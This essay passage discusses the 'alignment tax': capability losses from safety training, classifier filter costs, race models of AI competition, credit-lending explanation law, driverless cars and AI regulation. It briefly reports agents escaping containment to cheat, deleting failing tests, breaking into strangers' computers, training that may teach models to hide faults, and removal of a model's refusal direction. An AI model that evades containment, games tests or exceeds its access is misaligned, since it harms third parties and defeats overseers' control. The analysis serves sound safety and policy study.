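|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers (second row), though nobody intended it to affect safety. Developers who make a model more capable may then have to restore safety they had already trained into it.

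DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. This is probably because 1,000 examples of brief thinking taught the model to think briefly about everything. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less and removed about half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science test by eight points, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

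Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this way of producing a model. Their experiment can't support much more than that. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and included no ordinary reasoning problems, although OpenAI had shown three years earlier that mixing in old material prevents much of the loss. The harm score is also crude. One question that the researchers use as an example of a harmful request asks for a Spanish swear word. (The SafeChain model tried to answer it and got the word wrong.)

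Later work has mostly tried to find better training examples or to protect the parts of the network that matter for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes those parts during safety training. In Huang's results, SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only one point, and a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. This led to another idea, that a model may lose less when the examples resemble its own way of reasoning, since it then has to change only its conclusions. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes this further by steering a model towards refusal and having it write its own safety examples. It reports favourable trade-offs on two families of open models.

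*SAVeR²* (2026) first trains a model to consider safety while it reasons, then selects practice problems of medium difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or as zero if there is no drop. An improvement in reasoning would therefore count as zero tax rather than a negative tax, which matters when comparing its results with Anthropic's.

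The remaining losses look small on ordinary tests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) applied its own safety method to four open models with between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Across four tests of knowledge and common sense, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.3, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points. These models are smaller than the ones in which Anthropic saw the tax disappear. However, they had already had instruction training, so the figures cover only the effect of the added safety training. None of the tests requires the long reasoning that declined most in Huang's experiment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods for reducing the tax work but still leave a slight loss.

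### The running cost of filters

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. One classifier checks what the user sends, another checks what the model writes, and either can stop the exchange. This doesn't weaken the model's reasoning, but the developer has to pay to run the filters every time someone uses the model.

According to *next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's first published filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. The 23.7% increase was more than double the 10% that Leike had thought might be prohibitive.

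Filters use much of their computation to read input. To estimate how much computation a filter needs, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) sampled 1,000 real exchanges with Claude. The average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average output about 600, so a filter that checks everything has to read about 32 tokens of input for every token the model writes.

The next version avoids most of this extra computation by running a simpler filter first. As an invented example, suppose a careful classifier adds 24% to the compute for every exchange it examines, and a crude one adds 0.5%. If the crude one examines everything and passes on the most suspicious 2%, the average added compute is 0.5% + 0.02 × 24%, or about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system of this type, which also uses very simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It needs a fortieth as much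 compute as a single classifier that judges every exchange in full, and it refuses 0.05% of real traffic. That single classifier was a new baseline, not the filter from 2025, so dividing 23.7% by 40 would not give the new system's added compute. Still, ordinary engineering has clearly reduced the compute needed for filtering by a large amount.

### Does alignment pay for itself?

Some alignment researchers conclude from this history that people have worried too much about the alignment tax. Raw language models are hard to use for most paid work. RLHF restricts what they write, and customers want the restricted model. Developers adopted RLHF because they would have lost business without it, and it also made their models less toxic and more truthful. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to deploy a model without this training. On this view, researchers should look for more techniques that improve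 safety and capability together, since competition will spread them without the need for laws or agreements.

Critics reply that this argument credits safety with gains that came from something else. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and raters prefer both useful answers and harmless ones. A developer could tell them to ignore harm and would get a product at least as useful, as InstructGPT came close to showing. The effect of harmlessness training on capability should therefore be measured by comparing a helpful and harmless model with one that has had the same training in helpfulness alone, rather than with a raw model. Another objection is that if the money spent on safety would have bought more capability elsewhere, the developer has given up capability even if test scores went up.

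The critics are right about the baseline, and this changes how to read the evidence. The large negative tax, meaning a gain in capability, comes from training models to follow instructions. Training for harmlessness, where researchers have isolated its effect, usually imposes a small positive tax, such as some needless refusals, a few points lost on a test or a slightly higher computing bill. This still favors the optimists, because developers can accept a small tax.

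But safety training may reduce capability only slightly partly because it changes so little in the model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* used a known method to obtain models without safety training for its comparisons. Researchers find a single direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing, then adjust the weights so that the model can no longer represent it. The model stops refusing and keeps most of its abilities. If an outsider can remove a safety property that easily, it was probably never deeply connected to the rest of what the model does. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and concerns only refusals, so it doesn't show that safety in general is so loosely connected.

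The more serious objection is that human feedback can reward only what people notice. Raters notice a rude answer, an obvious falsehood or instructions for a robbery, but raters and customers who read a finished piece of work are much less likely to notice that the system cut corners to produce it. Training on approval could even teach a model to hide its faults.

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence for this objection. The agents that escaped their containment to cheat had been through safety training. They came from an industry that had used human feedback for years and whose chatbots were polite and usually refused to help with crimes. The training had worked on behaviour in conversation, but it did not carry over reliably to hours of unsupervised work. None of the tests behind the low tax estimates would have revealed this, because they measured knowledge, reasoning and refusals.

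The incidents do not show that preventing such behaviour would be expensive. Developers may have put too little effort into it, or rewarded finished tasks so strongly that the rewards overrode the safety training, as reasoning training seems to have done in Huang's experiment. Developers have a commercial reason to train out cheating that annoys customers, such as when an agent asked to repair a company's software deletes the tests that were failing. They have much less reason to stop an agent from finishing a job by breaking into somebody else's computer, because the customer gets what they wanted and the harm falls on a stranger.

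## Who pays: competition, customers and law

A developer that pays to protect strangers may also fall behind a rival that skips the precaution. Several researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out how much safety remains under that competitive pressure.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

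A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Its two options are worth:

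- staying behind: s(1 − e)
- cutting safety and winning: about s − Δ

Cutting safety is advantageous if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard could win by dropping its safety to 0.2, but winning would then be worth only 0.2, the same as it gets from the leader's possible success if it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win at just under 0.4. That is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind, so it would cut safety and overtake the leader.

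The paper also averages over possible leads. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.3 and e is still 0.5, two teams have an average lead of 0.1, so the leader's average safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With five teams the lead is usually smaller, and the chance rises to 90%. The chance is only 70% when two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

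Safety also improves when losing hurts less. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first example, the leader's safety would double to 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one way to make losing hurt less, which is for developers to promise in advance to share any enormous profits.

Armstrong and colleagues note that, unlike the teams in their model, real teams might dislike some rivals more than others, would be unsure of one another's capabilities, and would adjust their choices over time. Readers discussing the paper on LessWrong, in *AI arms race*, suggested adding a government regulator to the model. One also pointed out that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all.

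That last omission matters most here, because the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, which rules out a negative tax. The model also has no customers, only developers competing for a prize at the end of the race. It therefore models precautions that nobody outside the race would pay for.

### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the cost of safety vary. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

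performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, and α and β set how quickly results improve with each kind of spending. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It can be zero or negative if only safe products perform well in the market. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and good at driving.

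Multiplying all of a developer's spending by k multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by k^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all spending multiplies those odds by about 0.7 if θ is 2 and by about 1.2 if θ is 0.5. Raising the price of computing power therefore makes evenly matched developers safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. Computing power has been getting cheaper for decades, so if θ is high, safety will tend to decline unless something else offsets the effect. Jensen and colleagues tried a range of values for θ rather than measuring it, so nobody can yet tell from their model whether falling prices are making the leading developers more or less safe.

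Their results on subsidies suggest that governments could increase the chance of disaster by funding a careful competitor. A big enough subsidy to one developer can bring that chance close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can raise the chance by making the race closer. Helping the leader is usually better than helping a laggard. Even subsidizing the more cautious of two developers can increase the danger, because the other may take more risks to keep up, unless the difference in caution is very large.

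*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the research, concludes that changing the price of computing power alone is not very promising. Attaching conditions would probably work better, such as requiring developers to pass a safety audit to get a discount. The discount would directly offset part of the alignment tax.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Some developers might hold back voluntarily, hoping that others will follow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much that would help. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share. Gan took the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting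 group. At full speed, the companies spend half their computing power on this research, get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one company adopts the limit | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one company slows to 0.06%, its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%. The resulting reduction in risk across the industry is about 27% of what it would be if everyone followed the same rule. A company that holds back alone therefore gives up its chance of leading and makes everybody modestly safer.

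The exact percentages deserve little weight. They come from one group's judgments about an imagined scenario, and if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, any rule has much less risk to remove. The most effective rule is also close to a halt. At 0.06%, the dangerous period ends after 69 months only because computing power in the model doubles every six months. But the pattern is similar for the less drastic limits in the table, where one company's restraint achieves 28% to 30% of what a common rule would.

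### Lenders who must give reasons

American consumer lending is a good test of what happens when a law requires every competitor to provide a safety feature. Since 1976, US law has required lenders to tell people why they were refused credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets this to mean that the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders don't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, and the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

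*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two purposes behind the law. Lawmakers thought that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. They also wanted applicants to be able to correct errors and improve their chances next time.

The reasons for a refusal are easy to find with a simple scorecard. One method in the official guidance compares the refused applicant with people who only just passed. For example, if those people average 60 points for payment history and 40 for the length of their credit record, and the applicant has 35 and 30, the main reason is payment history, where the applicant is 25 points short rather than 10. Finding the reasons is much harder when a model combines hundreds of variables and the effect of each depends on the others.

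The law did not stop lenders from using such models, but it seems to have slowed them. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit FinRegLab drew up with a group of large banks, reports that logistic regression is still widely used and that banks in particular have been slow to adopt machine learning for deciding who gets credit. Banks also tend to prefer models with fewer inputs, while other lenders are more likely to use thousands. Banks do not widely use generative AI for these decisions because they doubt they can manage the risks.

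Lenders that do use machine learning have two ways to meet the requirement. They can restrict the model, for example by limiting the depth of its decision trees or preventing an extra missed payment from ever improving someone's score. Or they can use a more complex model, with separate software to work out which variables mattered. FinRegLab found that most of these lenders combine the two, in very different proportions. Cynthia Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes after the fact applies to the second method, which the law permits as long as the reasons are accurate.

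Deciding whether a reason is accurate can be difficult too. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for generating reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. *Navigating Disagreement* uses this procedure to examine what accuracy should mean, and shows that eight common tests measure different things. Suppose an applicant has a recent default and very high debts, either of which would justify a refusal. Removing only the default hardly changes the score, so by one type of test the default didn't matter. By another type, which keeps the default and removes everything else, it did. The paper argues that lenders should choose a test according to what the notice is for. An applicant who wants to qualify next year, for example, needs to hear about both problems.

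It is hard to say how much of the banks' caution comes from this one law. FinRegLab also mentions other regulations, technical difficulties and a shortage of people who understand the newer methods. Banks may be able to tolerate the requirement partly because readable models are only slightly less accurate on this type of data. A developer would have to give up far more to meet a law that demanded equally specific reasons from a language model.

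### Looser rules for banks

Since 2025, US regulators have weakened several of the rules around this requirement but not the requirement itself. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms, which was its plainest statement on the point. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including that circular, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The underlying law still applies to complex algorithms.

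On 22 April 2026 the CFPB went further with a rule that removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantaged a protected group (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Lenders now have one less reason to study how their models treat different groups. State laws fill part of the gap. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points to a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender whose AI models could have led to worse outcomes for Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

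Five days earlier, three banking regulators had replaced the guidance on models they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still states that risk increases with a model's complexity and that complex, important models need more thorough testing. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also dropped 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

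The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage these systems' risks under their general duties, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, the most detailed advice applies to the models that are easiest to understand.

Readable credit models have therefore lost some of their regulatory advantage. A lender that wants a more complex model now faces less scrutiny of its internal processes, but must still send each refused applicant the true reasons. If banks move quickly to complex models over the next few years, the older guidance probably held them back more than the duty to give reasons did. If they don't, that duty or the banks' own caution must have mattered more.

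### Waymo and Tesla

In driverless cars, the more cautious design has competed well without a law requiring it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, chose expensive hardware and a limited service. Its cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They compare what they sense with detailed maps Waymo prepares in advance, and they operate only in areas the company has approved.

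Tesla relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. In 2024 Tesla replaced much of the hand-written code in its driver-assistance software with a neural network trained end to end, which means it learns to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. The hardware is cheaper, and owners can use the software on most roads, but they have to watch the road and be ready to take over.

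Waymo's design is less capable than Tesla's at helping a driver almost anywhere, but for several years it was much more capable at driving without human supervision. Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo employees reported that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places. The percentage is rough because serious crashes are rare. Tesla's published figures for its driver-assistance software are not comparable, because a person supervises the software and can prevent a crash.

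The two designs have moved closer together. Waymo has been cutting costs that it no longer needs for safety. Its sixth-generation car, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five. Waymo's researchers have also built an experimental driving model that is trained end to end. Tesla accepted limits on where its cars could go once it took responsibility for the driving, and started its robotaxi service in a small part of one city.

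That responsibility is much of the reason driverless-car companies pay for safety. When a car has no driver, the victim of a crash knows whom to blame, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer may be much harder to trace, and no regulator issues permits for AI agents.

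Waymo also needed an owner that could cover many years of losses. A smaller company with the same design might have run out of money long before its caution became an advantage.

### Making a whole industry pay

A common reply to worries about the alignment tax is that governments routinely impose such taxes. Every new car sold in the United States must have front airbags. Airlines can't buy an uncertified airliner to save money, and drug companies have to run trials before they sell a medicine. These rules raise costs for every competitor, so a company loses little by complying. On this view, people who ask whether a safer AI design can compete are overlooking regulation, the most obvious way to help it.

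Adding a legal minimum for safety to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument. In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2, e was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 60%. If the law forbids either team to go below a safety of 0.6, the laggard can't win unless the leader's safety is above 0.8. The leader can therefore choose 0.8, which is safer than the law requires, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

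If the laggard is in another country and the rule binds only the leader, the leader has to stay at 0.6 and the laggard can overtake with a safety of just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is again about 60%, but the regulated team has lost. A weaker rule, at 0.45, would be worse than no rule, because the laggard would win at 0.25 and the risk would rise to 75%. A stricter rule, at 0.9, would let the laggard win at nearly 0.7, which is safer than the original race. So how bad a one-sided rule is depends on how strict it is and how much one minds the other country winning.

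Jensen and colleagues make the political version of this objection. Because AI development is international, each country has a reason to regulate less than it should so that its own developers stay ahead.

In other industries, governments regulate foreign companies by applying rules to whatever is sold in their market. A Japanese car needs airbags to be sold in Ohio. The European Union's AI Act likewise covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Foreign developers who want European customers therefore have a reason to comply. But rules on sales don't cover a system that a company or an army uses only in its own country, and a sufficiently dangerous system could harm people in countries where it was never sold.

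The familiar examples also mostly involve adding something to an existing product, such as airbags, which did not require a different kind of engine. Replacing a technology with one that works on different principles seems harder, since the move from fossil fuels to solar and wind power has been slow even with large subsidies. Requiring filters or audits for language models would be like requiring airbags, but a rule that effectively required weight-sparse networks, or systems that only answer questions, would be closer to banning petrol cars before anyone had an affordable electric one.

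Regulation can also cost the maker of a safer design more than its rivals. Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, faced medical requirements that general chatbots avoided. A government that wants companies to share a safety tax has to stop them from escaping it by describing the same service differently.

So far, laws aimed at the leading AI developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It sets no minimum level of safety for models. Complying adds very little to the expenses of companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power, and they can decide how much to spend on the plans themselves.

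### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia had signed. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

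The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan adds that it places no limit on how fast companies develop AI and does not require them to publish what the auditors find.

Gan's model suggests that audits alone would leave a high risk of catastrophe. If audits led all three companies to raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would move faster once each step was less dangerous. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to about 4%.

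Gan's model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. In the model, they respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research and 25% into safety, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because they care only about the prize at the end, but real companies need income along the way. It is still plausible that companies would speed up to some extent, because better brakes can lead people to drive faster and an audit does not reduce what a company gains by being first.

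The accord could nevertheless make a law easier to pass. Its text says that it may make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations over time, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. Companies that already pay for outside audits have a commercial reason to want their competitors to pay too. A law would also spare companies the legal risk of private agreements. Rivals who meet to agree on standards may violate competition law, and the risk would be greater if they agreed to slow down.

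Such a law would bind American developers that did not sign, but it would not by itself bind DeepSeek or other developers abroad. American companies could probably bear the extra expense, because an audit costs little compared with a training run. A legal limit on the speed of research would put them at a much greater disadvantage if it did not apply abroad, and they have not committed to such a limit even among themselves.
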